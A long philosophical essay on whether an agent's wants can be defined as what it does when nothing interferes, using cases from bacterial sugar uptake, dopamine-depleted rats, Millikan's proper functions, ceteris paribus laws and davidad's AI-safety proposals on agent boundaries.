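Jamie Whyte's "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991) uses the idea that Russell left at the bottom of the cliff. A hungry man who drinks a pint of sour milk may lose his appetite, but he won't reach for sour milk the next time he is hungry. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out the theory formally. For what Whyte calls basic desires, the condition is roughly this:

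D is a desire for G if D causes an action A, A causes G, G ends D, and D's ending makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Suppose someone wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and finds some. The chocolate ends her desire and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has it, so the theory counts chocolate as what she wanted. A punch that ends a man's desire for an apple doesn't make him more likely to seek out the person who hit him the next time he wants one. The theory can therefore conclude that he didn't want the punch without anyone having to decide whether it was an accident.

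Some desires can't fit this pattern. A person who wants to be cremated can't learn from the cremation, because they will be dead. Whyte therefore extended the theory in two steps. First, once we know what some desires are for, we can work out what the beliefs that guide them mean. A belief is true in just those circumstances in which the actions it helps to cause would fulfil the desire behind them. For example, the belief that leads someone who wants chocolate to go to the fridge is true if there is chocolate in it. Second, we use these beliefs to interpret the remaining desires, much as Stalnaker proposed.

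Chandler argues that the extension can't get started. The same belief about the fridge may also guide her when she wants to hide the chocolate from her brother. To say what the belief means, we need to know what *all* the desires it works with are for, and those include the desires we hoped to use the belief to interpret. If it works with no other desire, it can't help us interpret one. A defender might take the basic desires as known and try to solve for all the beliefs and other desires at once, as with simultaneous equations, but there might be more than one solution. Chandler also doubts the last step, which, like Stalnaker's formula, counts side effects such as the gin drinker's dirty glass as wanted.

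Whyte himself raised two problems with basic desires. If someone slips cherries into Prema's handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but the desire continues and she learns nothing. If she wants real cherries and eats good imitations, the desire ends and she goes back to the same stall. His remedy was to consider what would happen under normal conditions, meaning conditions in which the result would still end and reinforce the desire however much her perception improved. These need not be the usual conditions, because mistakes can be usual. Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) objected that we can't tell what counts as an improvement without assuming what Prema wants. Whyte could perhaps define improvement as telling more things apart. But a finer palate might make Prema fussy about acidity, and we would then learn what she would want with that palate rather than what she wants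 now.

Bad luck is also a problem for Whyte's theory. A child gets the ice cream she has been asking for all week, catches a stomach bug that night and avoids ice cream for a year. She wanted it, but getting it made her less likely to seek it again. Whyte has to say that the bug made conditions abnormal, so his theory needs a baseline just as W(s) does.

### Dretske and Schroeder on reward

Chandler compares Whyte's account with the one in Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets water. The water makes the rat more likely to press again if it is thirsty, but makes little difference otherwise. Thirst is thus an internal state that makes water rewarding. For Dretske, a basic desire is a state of this kind, and the thing desired is whatever the state makes rewarding.

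Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), placed the reward further inside the agent. On his theory, to want P is to treat P as a reward, which means that representing P as true contributes to a signal that drives learning. He meant "learning" in the computational sense, in which a signal strengthens the connections that have just been active. In humans, he identified this signal with the release of dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to affect others.

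This theory has two advantages over Russell's. It allows a desire to continue after its owner gets what she wants, as many desires do. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe, for example, still wants it after hearing that she is. The theory can also account for the patient whose injury destroyed every disposition to act. If news that her daughter is safe would still produce the learning signal, the patient still wants her daughter to be safe.

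The problem is that learning seems to be an effect of wanting, not wanting itself. If an illness stopped a man from learning anything by reward, it would be odd to conclude at once that he no longer wanted food, especially if he still ate. Schroeder can reply that the man's brain may still produce the signal although it no longer has its usual effect. But the theory identifies the signal by its effect on learning, so he then has to appeal to its effect in healthy people, or in this man before he fell ill.

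All three accounts also exclude simple systems such as the ball, which learns nothing. *E. coli* is less simple than it looks, because when lactose enters the cell, it makes more of the protein that brings lactose in. This resembles reinforcement, since one intake makes the next more likely. However, TMG, a synthetic relative of lactose, enters through the same protein and has the same effect, so if this is enough for wanting, the bacterium wants TMG even though it can't feed on it.

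### Nutrients and viruses

A cell also lets in things that kill it. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a post about protecting agents by protecting their boundaries, Chris Lakin asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary when it infects the cell. He noted that viruses generally don't break through the membrane, and that the cell lets some of them in. He then asked the same question about nutrients, and could not say how the two cases differed without mentioning preferences.

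Here too, the unimpeded-behaviour definition cannot use the cell's preferences to sort the intakes, because it is supposed to determine what those preferences are. *E. coli* is a good test case because the virus phage lambda attaches to a protein in the outer membrane that normally lets in maltose, a sugar. If e₀ is a drop of water containing maltose and phage, and nothing stops either, then both go on the list a. We could choose a drop with no phage, but we would need a reason, independent of the cell's preferences, to treat the phage as interference and the maltose as an offer.

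Once inside, the maltose helps the cell maintain itself, while the phage can make the cell produce more phages and then burst it. This difference separates the two without mentioning preferences, but defining wants by it would replace wanting with survival. People want cigarettes, and they want sweeteners that do nothing to keep them alive. We could instead ask what the protein evolved to admit, which makes the cell's ancestry the standard of what is normal.

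One commenter on the post proposed a different test for when something pierces a boundary. An influence does so if it makes the model that treats the system as an agent with ordinary perceptions and actions predict less accurately than the best rival model that allows other influences to cross the boundary. This test gives the right answer for the cell, because a model of a bacterium that feeds, grows and divides still predicts what the cell does after the maltose enters, but fails once the cell starts to assemble phages.

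But the test measures how unusual an influence is, not how unwelcome. A medicine that repaired a damaged cell might also make it behave in ways the model didn't predict. If nearly every cell in a population carried a virus, the model that fitted them best would already include the virus. In the same comment, an input counts as ordinary within certain "operating conditions", which someone has to define.

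We can't use learning to rule out the phage as something the cell wants, because the phage bursts the cell before it can learn from the infection. A creature with beliefs might have let the phage in by mistake, and we could ask whether it would still do so if it knew what the phage was, but a bacterium has no beliefs to correct. So I think anyone using the definition has to either accept that the cell wants the phage or add an outside standard, such as survival or ancestry.

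### Poisoned soup and a believed advertisement

People are an easier case because they have beliefs. If a woman eats soup that someone has poisoned with arsenic, she absorbs both unimpeded, so both are on her list of wants. Russell's account does somewhat better, as long as the soup ends her hunger before the arsenic makes her ill. The belief test from the theory of outputs does better still, because her intake of soup follows her beliefs about where it is and her intake of arsenic doesn't. If she believed that the arsenic was in the bread, she would leave the bread and eat the soup.

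An advertisement is a harder case because the person absorbs a belief. Suppose a poster persuades a man that a tonic will cure his baldness, and he buys a bottle and drinks it. He wants the tonic only as a means to hair, and wouldn't buy it if he knew that it was coloured water. We can't apply the same test to the claim on the poster, because nobody can believe a claim while knowing it to be false. Presumably he wants to know how to get his hair back, and the poster gave him a belief that he couldn't tell apart from knowledge, much as Prema couldn't tell the imitation cherries from real ones.

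According to the commenter who proposed the prediction test, you don't violate someone's boundary by offering him a bad trade that you know he will accept because of an advertisement he happens to have seen, since you are only exploiting tendencies he already has. Showing him the advertisement yourself may or may not violate it. The commenter called this a weak point, because the usual kinds of advertising are already quite bad and a test based on what is usual permits them.

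Advertisers can also create the want they claim to serve. Russell observed that believing one desires something often causes a real desire for it. His example is a jilted lover who is too proud to admit that he wants revenge, decides that he wants to travel round the world, and then really does want to go. Similarly, if a poster persuades a woman that she has always wanted to go on a cruise, she may start wanting to. If she then books one, her booking shows that she wants to go now, but it does not show that she wanted to before she saw the poster.

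### Rats that liked sugar and did not look for it

In the cases so far, agents that accept a thing have mostly sought it too. In 1989 Kent Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson reported an experiment in which rats did one without the other. Researchers already knew that rats stop eating and drinking if a toxin called 6-hydroxydopamine destroys most of the dopamine in their brains. Such rats starve next to a heap of food unless someone feeds them by tube. A popular explanation, proposed by Roy Wise, was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, so food no longer pleased these rats.

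If that were right, sugar should stop tasting good to them. Rats show whether they like a taste by movements of the face and mouth. They lick and stick out their tongues at sugar, and they gape and shake their heads at bitter quinine, which helps to get rid of it. The experimenters put the solutions directly into the rats' mouths, so the rats didn't have to fetch them, and analysed these movements. The rats that had stopped eating reacted to the tastes normally.

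Berridge and Robinson extended the work in 1998 with rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. These rats also reacted normally to sugar and quinine. They could learn to dislike a taste paired with illness, and a drug that makes food taste better to ordinary rats worked on them too. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, but not for "liking", the pleasure of getting it. They put the words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious.

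Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied the opposite change in mice with a mutation that raised the level of dopamine between their nerve cells by about 70 per cent. The mice ate more, and they left the start box faster and stopped less often in a runway with something sweet at the end. But they showed no more signs of liking sugar than ordinary mice did.

The depleted rat is a difficult case for the unimpeded-behaviour definition. Nothing restrains it and food is within reach, but it doesn't eat. If wants are outputs, it doesn't want to eat. If they are absorbed inputs, it wants sugar, because it makes movements to take in sugar placed in its mouth and to expel quinine. The formula includes both outputs and absorbed inputs, so its result depends on whether e₀ is a cage with food in it or a cage with a tube that delivers sugar to the tongue. I think it is better to say that the rat would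 enjoy sugar but doesn't want it. Acceptance is then evidence of liking, and it is evidence of wanting only in creatures in which liking and wanting occur together.

The result also bears on the learning theories. If dopamine carries the learning signal, Schroeder's theory implies that a rat with almost no dopamine has almost no desires, which fits its failure to look for food. But the same rats still learned to dislike tastes. Schroeder could answer that the signal he has in mind is needed for learning to repeat an action but not for learning to dislike a taste. That is reasonable, although it makes his theory depend on details of the brain that are still disputed.

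Most neuroscientists now accept some distinction between wanting and liking, but they disagree about what dopamine does. On the best-known rival view, set out by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague in 1997, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and the animal uses this signal to learn what to expect next time. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued from recordings in mice that the signals better fit a kind of learning that works backwards from a significant event to find its cause. Dopamine may also be less separate from pleasure in people than in rats. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) played music to 27 volunteers after giving them a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks some of its effects, or a placebo, in separate sessions. The volunteers enjoyed the music more on the drug that raises dopamine and less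 on the one that blocks it. This doesn't overturn the work on rats, which measured lip-licking in response to sugar rather than reported enjoyment of music, but it is a reason not to assume that the rat result applies to every pleasure.

### Wanting what one doesn't need

A starving rat that ignores its food still needs food badly. *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* implies that the rat therefore wants food, whatever it does or enjoys. Hunter's theory also gives the simplest solution to the puzzle about the virus. A healthy bacterium needs nutrients but not phages, so it wants only the nutrients, even though both enter by the same route.

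Hunter gives several answers to the obvious objection that people want plenty of things they don't need, such as another scoop of ice cream. Needs vary in urgency, and everybody needs a little joy at times, which ice cream can provide. We may say that we "merely want" it to avoid exaggerating how much it matters. People can also acquire needs by choosing what to do. For example, Henry takes up cycling, and a good cyclist needs proper shoes, so Henry wants them if he doesn't have them. But if Susan, an assassin without a weapon, ought not to be an assassin, Hunter is inclined to say that she doesn't really need a weapon, and so only thinks she wants one.

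Hunter gives the same reply about ordinary mistakes, saying that the person only thinks she wants the thing. Sarah carries a new computer to the till because hers has broken, unaware that her wife has already bought her another. According to him, Sarah doesn't want a computer, since she doesn't lack one. She believes that she wants one, and that belief is enough to explain what she is doing. He could say something similar about the man with the tonic, who doesn't need coloured water and so only believes that he wants it.

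This account is neat, but it relies too heavily on belief. Hunter himself says that knowing one wants something does not dispose a person to get it. His example is a football coach who learns that she needs more training to be a good one. She could take the course, or she could give up coaching to keep her weekends for her family. Both are intelligible responses to the same known need. If she gives up coaching, the natural explanation is that she wants time with her family more than she wants to coach. Hunter could say that time with her family meets a greater need, but people often act on the lesser need while knowing which is greater. Most theories of desire are about what leads people to act on one need rather than another, and a list of what they lack and need doesn't include that.

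## What counts as interference

Under the unimpeded-behaviour definition, whether a rat without dopamine wants sugar depends on its cage. The rat eats nothing when food is on the floor but swallows when a tube is placed at its tongue, though nothing is in its way in either cage. Every use of the definition has this problem, because "nothing in the way" does not pick out one situation, and W(s) = f(s, e₀) can give different wants depending on which situation we choose as e₀.

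We cannot reach e₀ by removing everything that could stop the system. For the woman in the locked room, we would remove the lock, but the floor also stops her from falling. If we remove the floor too, the definition implies that she wants to fall into the flat below. For the bacterium, the water that slows it down is also what it pushes against to swim, so in a vacuum it would meet no resistance but could not swim.

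Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that claims about dispositions always carry unstated conditions of this kind. Her desk lamp tends to light up when someone presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged, under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not if it has no oxygen or has just swallowed cyanide. The cyanide is an intrusion, whereas the mouse needs oxygen and the lamp needs to be plugged in. So e₀ has to contain what the agent needs as well as exclude what interferes with it, and a rule that only removed things could never produce it.

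### Two sugars

In bacteria, two reasonable baselines can give different wants. When *E. coli* grows in a mixture of glucose and lactose, it uses up the glucose first, briefly stops growing, and then grows on the lactose. The biologist Jacques Monod discovered this pattern, called diauxic growth. He measured the growth of *E. coli* and two other species on combinations of sugars. *Integration of transcriptional inputs at promoters of the arabinose catabolic pathway* recounts that some combinations gave a single smooth growth curve, while others gave two phases with a lag between them.

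The switch depends largely on a protein called EIIA, which passes phosphate groups along a chain that ends with the incoming glucose. While glucose is coming in, EIIA keeps passing on its phosphate, so most EIIA molecules have none attached. In that form, EIIA binds to and blocks the proteins that carry certain other sugars, including lactose, into the cell. This is called inducer exclusion because it keeps out the lactose that would induce the cell to make the proteins for using it.

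When EIIA has its phosphate, it also stimulates an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that helps switch on the genes for using other sugars. While the cell is growing on glucose, it has little cyclic AMP, so those genes stay mostly off. Once the glucose runs out, EIIA keeps its phosphate, the lactose carriers are free to work, and cyclic AMP levels rise. The pause occurs because the cell still has to make enough of the proteins it needs to use lactose.

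| Sugar in the water | Glucose taken in | Lactose taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Hardly any until the glucose is almost gone |
| Glucose only | Yes | None, since there is none |
| Lactose only | None, since there is none | Yes, after a pause if the cell has been living on glucose |
| Neither | None | None |

The cell wants glucose and not lactose if the baseline e₀ is the drop with both sugars, but it wants lactose if e₀ is the drop with only lactose. Neither drop contains anything we would ordinarily call an obstacle. The result for the lactose-only drop also depends on how long we watch, because a cell that has just come from glucose takes in almost no lactose at first. A baseline therefore has to include a length of time as well as a place.

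When a cell takes glucose before lactose, the glucose may be interfering with a want for lactose, or the order may reveal a preference. Biologists describe it both ways. *Metabolic Regulation of a Bacterial Cell System with Emphasis on Escherichia coli* calls glucose the preferred source of carbon in many organisms, adds that its presence often prevents the use of others, and says this preference is called "glucose repression".

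The argument that glucose interferes is that the cell starts taking in lactose if we remove the glucose, just as the dog eats the meat if its owner lets go. But unlike the dog, which its owner holds back, the cell shuts the lactose out with its own protein. Similarly, if a man eats stew instead of the bread he would otherwise have eaten, we wouldn't say that the stew interfered with him.

The order also seems sensible. According to *Regulation of metabolism in Escherichia coli during growth on mixtures*, bacteria usually start with the sugar on which they grow fastest. *Glucose Transport in Escherichia coli* explains that lactose takes more work because the cell has to split it into glucose and galactose, which then leave the cell, and take the glucose in again through the usual route. Still, *Emergent Lag Phase in Flux-Regulation Models of Bacterial Growth* notes that nobody knows exactly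 when using the sugars one at a time is better than using both at once but less efficiently.

We cannot tell from the pattern of intake whether anything is blocking the lactose. In some of the models in *An ensemble of mathematical models showing diauxic growth behaviour*, neither sugar inhibits the use of the other. Each sugar prompts the cell to make the enzymes for using it. If one sugar has an advantage, such as faster uptake, its enzymes accumulate, while growth dilutes the enzymes for the other. This also produces diauxic growth. So two cells could match in every row of the table even if only one of them had a mechanism for blocking lactose.

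We could try to settle the matter by disabling the mechanism. *Transcriptional effects of CRP\* expression in Escherichia coli* describes mutants that depend less on cyclic AMP to switch on the genes for other sugars. But the mutation changes s, so what the mutants take in is evidence about what the mutants want, and doesn't show that the original cell wanted lactose all along.

On balance, it is better to say that the cell prefers glucose. But a preference describes how the cell responds to several offers, and W(s) records its response to only one. We can fix this by replacing e₀ with a set of baselines, one for each offer, and saying that the cell wants lactose when it cannot get glucose. This small change improves the definition, but each baseline still has to leave out antibiotics, boiling water and whatever else would spoil the test, so we still need to know what interference is.

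### Obstacles and averages

The simplest definition of interference, an obstacle outside the system, covers the lock and the wedge but is too broad because it also covers the floor. It is also too narrow, because interference has to include pushes as well as obstacles. If someone kicks the ball up the slope, nothing stands in its way, yet we would not want to conclude that the ball wants to go uphill. Similarly, a woman whom a crowd carries through an open door has not shown that she wanted to leave. But if pushes count as interference, it is hard to say why the push of the water on a swimming bacterium doesn't.

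If we say that nothing interferes when circumstances are usual, we have to specify where they are usual. Floors are usual for people, and kicks are unusual for balls on slopes. But Millikan points out that average conditions in the universe are those of nearly empty space at nearly absolute zero. Average conditions on earth are not much better, because they have varied enormously and being under water is normal for a shark but fatal for a mouse. Taking the average for each species raises a different problem. Suppose someone threw every mouse except one into outer space. The main thing the remaining mouse was disposed to do in normal conditions would then presumably be to explode, because average conditions for mice would be those of outer space.

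Nobody will do that to mice, but people do keep whole populations in unusual conditions. Most hens live on farms. If farmers kept nearly all of them in cages too small to spread their wings, cages would be usual for hens, and the definition would imply that no hen wants to spread its wings. The same problem could arise for any group that has been restrained for long enough. What usually happens is also a poor guide to what a behaviour is for. *Meaning Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Houston, gives the example of sperm, whose purpose is to fertilize an ovum, although hardly any do.

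We could choose the best circumstances as our baseline instead of the usual ones. Millikan observes that for Amos these would include a world without cats, a drug in his water that stops his cells from ageing and, if he is diabetic, someone to give him insulin. He would never run from a cat in such a world, so that baseline would leave out one of the most obvious wants a mouse has.

### Natural and forced motion

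Aristotle had a more principled way of deciding which influences count as interference. Book II of his *Physics* defines the nature of a thing as an inner source of movement and rest, and Book VIII distinguishes natural motion from forced motion. A stone falls by nature and rises only if something throws it. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle says that fire and earth move towards their own places "when nothing obstructs", and he compares this with nourishment and healing, which also proceed when nothing hinders them.

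This is close to W(s). Aristotle also considered what happens when someone removes the obstruction. In *Physics*, he says that a man who pulls away a pillar from under a roof, or takes a stone off a wineskin it was holding under water, is only the "accidental cause" of the motion that follows. Leibniz's active force, which needs only the removal of an impediment to act, belongs to the same tradition.

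Aristotle's distinction deals well with the kick. The ball goes uphill because of something outside it, so that motion is forced and isn't evidence of what the ball wants. The distinction also supports the view that *E. coli* prefers glucose, because the cell shuts out lactose by a process of its own. But by the same reasoning, no process that starts inside an agent counts as interference. Some people's immune systems destroy the cells that make their insulin, and most of those people would call that interference even though it starts inside them.

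It is also hard to say where a motion comes from. Aristotle admitted this difficulty about heavy things when they fall. He concluded that a falling thing doesn't move itself, and that it contains a source "of suffering" motion, not of causing it. So he would not have accepted the ball's rolling as the ball's own act, let alone as a want. Newton's theory makes the difficulty worse. The earth pulls a falling stone down, so its fall has an outside cause and would count as forced. Left to itself, the stone would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. So if we apply the distinction to modern physics, the ball behind its wedge does not want to roll downhill. We can conclude that it does only if we decide in advance that gravity is part of the baseline.

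### The conditions of selection

Millikan also looks for what is natural to a thing, but in its past. In work she began publishing in 1984, she defined an item's "proper function". Roughly, an item has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them leave descendants with hearts. An item can also get its function from whatever produced it, so a new design of can opener has a function even though it copies nothing.

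Normal conditions are, at the least, something like those in which the dispositions of an animal's ancestors helped them survive. For Amos, these include air and cats to run from, no matter how many other mice are in outer space. Normal conditions don't have to be common. A sperm's normal conditions include an ovum it can reach, although few sperm meet one.

This candidate is the most successful so far. It explains why oxygen belongs in e₀ and cyanide doesn't, without referring to what the mouse wants. It also gives a reason to treat the protein EIIA differently from a drug that jams the lactose carrier. EIIA shuts out lactose because doing so helped the cell's ancestors, whereas the drug's effect has no such history.

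However, the ancestors of a present-day animal lived in many different conditions. People's liking for sugar probably helped their ancestors when sugar was scarce. If e₀ is a time of scarcity, a man with a full larder wants to eat all the cake he can find, but if e₀ is a time of plenty, he may want only one slice. His appetite presumably did some good in both conditions. History rules out the vacuum and the cyanide as baselines, but it leaves a range of others, and what the man wants can depend on which one is used.

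Some systems have no such history. Imagine that scattered molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of a living woman. The double would behave just as she does, but on Millikan's definition, neither its heart nor its scratching would have a function. So it would have no normal conditions, and the definition would not give it any wants. Millikan accepts the result about functions. She compares the double to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people who know what "gold" means, and she argues that a definition of this sort should explain the things that actually exist, not every imaginable case. This reply is fair if the aim is to explain hearts and mating displays. It is less convincing about wants, because the double would look for food, complain about the cold and seem to mean it.

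Millikan's account also supports the unimpeded-behaviour definition less than it might seem to. She treats an animal's present dispositions as signs of its purposes, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acidity. A diseased heart has the function of pumping even if it would not pump under any circumstances. Once we know enough about a creature's ancestors to say which conditions are normal for it, we may also know enough to say what its behaviour is for. In that case, f(s, e₀) is only evidence of a purpose that the creature's ancestral history already determines.

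### The circle

Someone might reject all these proposals and suggest instead that interference is whatever the agent itself would call interference. The woman, for example, can tell us that the lock is in her way and that the floor is not.

This test gives sensible results for adults who are clear about what they want, including in cases that the other tests get wrong. A patient who has agreed to an operation does not regard the surgeon's knife as an interference, even though it is an outside force, rare in her life, and unlike anything in her ancestors' lives. But the bacterium cannot call anything an interference, and people are inconsistent about what they call one. A gambler asks a casino to turn him away if he ever comes back, then comes back and shouts at the doorman for getting in his way. It is unclear which of his statements we should use.

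A more serious problem is that the definition may be circular. When the woman says that the lock is in her way, she means that it stops her from doing something she wants to do. If that is what interference is, the definition of what an agent wants already relies on what the agent wants.

1. A system wants something if and only if it would do it or take it in when nothing interferes.
2. Something interferes with a system if and only if it frustrates one of the system's wants.
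3. By the second premise, we have to know what the system wants before we can tell which circumstances are free of interference.
4. By the first premise, we have to know which circumstances are free of interference before we can tell what the system wants.
5. So the definition cannot tell us what any system wants unless we already know.

A circle of this kind isn't always fatal. Two equations can each mention the unknown in the other and still have exactly one solution. Here we are looking for a list of wants W such that

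W = f(s, e₀), where e₀ is a situation that frustrates nothing in W

The two sugars show that there can be more than one solution. Suppose the bacterium wants lactose. Then glucose frustrates this want, so e₀ has to be the drop with only lactose, where the cell takes in lactose. Now suppose it wants glucose and not lactose. The drop with both sugars frustrates nothing, so it can be e₀, and there the cell takes in glucose and leaves the lactose. In each case the behaviour in e₀ confirms the want we assumed, and the definition doesn't favour either answer.

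The first premise is the definition, so its defender has to reject the second. Interference can't be just anything that changes the system's outputs and intakes, since putting food in front of a dog does that. The defender needs a standard that counts the leash as interference but not the food, without mentioning what the dog wants. Averages, natures and ancestry were all attempts to supply one. Baumann objected that Russell had no such standard for "accidents", and the same objection applies to anyone who says that nothing interferes when the system is "working properly". As Millikan observes, a mechanism works properly when it works as it is supposed to, and what it is supposed to do was the original question.

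### Unless something stopped it

A vague notion of interference is a problem even if it isn't circular. Suppose someone claims that a dog wants to climb trees, and we point out that it never climbs them. He replies that it would if nothing interfered. If he can count anything as interference, no observation can refute his claim.

Philosophers of science know this problem from generalizations that hold *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal), such as the law that a rise in demand raises prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents it as a dilemma. Such a law is false if we read it strictly, because it has exceptions, but if we read it as "all As are Bs, if nothing interferes", it may be true only because it means that all As are Bs except when they aren't.

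To solve this problem, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) treated the clause as a promise that every exception has an explanation, and that there is evidence for this explanation besides the exception itself. John Earman and John Roberts objected that this would allow the "law" that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and we have plenty of independent evidence about the structure of wood. The promise is therefore kept, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Gerhard Schurz showed that the same rule would establish that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

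The unimpeded-behaviour definition has some protection against the first of these examples because it holds s fixed and lets only the surroundings vary. The structure of the wood is part of the ball, so it doesn't count as interference when the ball fails to conduct. Likewise, we can't say that a dog wants to recite poetry and that only its brain prevents it.

But the missing kangaroo is outside the person, so holding s fixed does not help. The ball on the slope would roll uphill in a strong enough wind. Someone could argue that it wants to roll uphill by choosing the gale as e₀ and describing calm air as the thing that stops it. In general, if a system in state s would do A in some situation e, then choosing e as e₀ makes it true that the system wants to do A. We can rule out only behaviour that the system would not show in any situation.

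The remedy is to fix e₀ before looking at the behaviour and keep it the same for every claim about the system. Marc Lange argues that scientists do something like this without writing out a full list of exceptions. He contrasts them with a runner who says she can run a mile in four minutes but commits herself to nothing, because after each failure she adds another condition, such as "except on this track". Ecologists have a law about how the number of species on an island increases with its area. The law can fail where farmers decide which animals live on the island, but ecologists know without being told that it doesn't cover such cases.

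In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange gives the example that only aristocrats became commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, distinguished himself by his gallantry, "or something like that". Readers understand roughly which other exceptions the last phrase covers. Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris paribus, there is no problem of provisos*, remain unconvinced that anyone has given an acceptable account of how such clauses avoid triviality. Even so, Lange seems to be right that people can use them in practice. Two vets would probably agree that a muzzle interferes with a dog's eating and that an empty bowl doesn't test its appetite.

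A drawback is that an agent's wants then depend on who is asking. Ecologists leave out the farms because of what they are trying to explain, but an agricultural economist studying the same island would include them.

Writers on dispositions make the same remedy more explicit. A glass in protective packing would not break if someone struck it, so it is unclear whether it is disposed to break when struck. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes to David Lewis, is that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. We could treat wants the same way by replacing W(s) with W(s, e₀), so that the bacterium wants lactose relative to one drop and glucose relative to another. These statements are clear and testable, but the definition was meant to identify what the bacterium wants without relativizing it to a particular drop.

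### Interference as prediction error

In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed the prediction test that separates a nutrient from a virus. He hoped to define one kind of interference without mentioning preferences. He wanted to specify what powerful AI systems must not do to people rather than to define wanting, but a test that worked for his purpose might also give us e₀.

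In symbols, let M be a simplified causal model in which outside influences reach the inside of a system only through its perceptions and actions, and let M* be the best rival that draws the boundary in the same place but lets influences cross it anywhere. An outside event x pierces the boundary if

error(M) − error(M*) is greater with x than without x

For example, M, which includes only what a man sees and hears, might predict that he will sit down when he hears bad news. If someone hits him on the head, he also goes down. M does not predict this, but a model that lets the blow act directly on his brain does. We could then say that an agent is unimpeded when nothing pierces the boundary.

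Another commenter asked whether distracting someone by talking would count as piercing. Davidad thought it probably would not, because speech enters through the ears in the way that M expects, and only a sound that causes damage or lies far outside ordinary experience would pierce the boundary. This is reasonable as a rule about harm but less reasonable as a baseline for wanting. If a man's neighbour talks to him all evening while he is trying to write a letter, nothing has pierced his boundary, so that evening could serve as e₀. If he writes nothing, the definition implies that he didn't want to write the letter.

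Starvation is a harder case for this test. Davidad said that destroying all of a person's sources of food, without touching her body, would almost surely not pierce her boundary. A reader of *Protecting agent boundaries* objected that someone could wipe out humanity in the same way by blocking the sun. Davidad agreed that boundaries are not enough for safety, and he would add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. Anyone who borrows his test to define wants has to make a similar addition. Otherwise a woman whose food has been destroyed counts as unimpeded, and because she eats nothing, the definition implies that she does not want food. But it is hard to explain why the addition should include bread and not cigarettes without saying something about what people want or need.

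The test seems best suited to confinement, but it can miss barriers that are redundant. If someone encases a house in concrete while its owner is inside, that probably pierces his boundary, because M expects that a person can walk to the nearby streets. Davidad added that if the man is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete would not increase the error. Now suppose that the door of the woman in the locked room has two locks. When either is shut, shutting the other makes no difference to how well M predicts her movements, so neither lock, taken alone, counts as interfering with her. We can avoid this by comparing her actual situation with one in which both locks are open, but then we have chosen the comparison ourselves, when the test was supposed to determine it.

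davidad conceded that advertising is a weak point, since the familiar kinds don't pierce anyone's boundary, however bad they are. He wanted additional criteria for psychological harm. One suggestion was to forbid autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people at all. Another was to use a criterion for deception, which would require a model of what people believe. Under the definition of wanting, e₀ can therefore contain as much advertising as people are used to. The man who bought coloured water for his baldness counts as having wanted the tonic, and a more persuasive poster would have interfered with him only if it persuaded in an unfamiliar way. What people are used to is a matter of averages, so the test has the same weakness as in the case of the caged hens.

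In a later exchange, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he gave the example of a patient who agrees to have a tumour cut out. A rule that protected boundaries regardless of consent would forbid the operation. To allow it, he looked to Andrew Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", through which a person could permit others to cross her boundary, though he said he didn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. Such a protocol may be what AI safety needs, but the operation then counts as harmless because the patient has agreed to it, and she presumably agreed because she wants the tumour out.

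### Fear, habit and the unwilling addict

Most of the interference so far has come from outside the agent. But a man on a diving board may climb back down because he is afraid, even though nobody is holding him, and a woman who means to stop at the chemist's on her way home may drive past out of habit. We would naturally say that fear stopped the man from doing what he wanted, and that habit stopped the woman.

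The formula cannot express this. Fear and habit belong to s, and moving a system into e₀ changes only its surroundings. So W(s) implies that the man wants to climb down and that the woman wants to drive past the chemist's. Philosophers have a similar dispute about dispositions in general. According to *On Dispositional Masks*, Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle hold that something that interferes with a thing's disposition can be part of the thing itself, and Sungho Choi denies it. If Choi is right about people too, the man on the board never had a disposition to jump for his fear to mask.

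We could let e₀ include changes inside the agent, such as the absence of fear, but it is even harder to decide what to remove from a mind than from a room. The man would dive if he had no fear, but he would never have climbed up if he had not wished to impress his friends. The same problem arises with competing desires. The man who gets up to make breakfast would have stayed in bed if he had had nothing to do, and would have got up sooner if he had not liked being in bed. In each case, what the man wants under this definition depends on which desire we count as the interference.

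In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which the choice of what counts as interference seems less arbitrary. A man addicted to a drug wants to take it and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this kind of want, about which desire should move one to act, a second-order volition. The man takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thought he could sensibly say that what moves him to take it is "a force other than his own", as quoted in notes from Pomona College.

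Frankfurt compared the unwilling addict with another addict, whom he called a wanton. The wanton may also have conflicting desires about the drug, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. If the drug is on a table in front of each man, with nothing in the way, both take it. W(s) is therefore the same for both, although the unwilling addict is doing what he would most like to stop doing.

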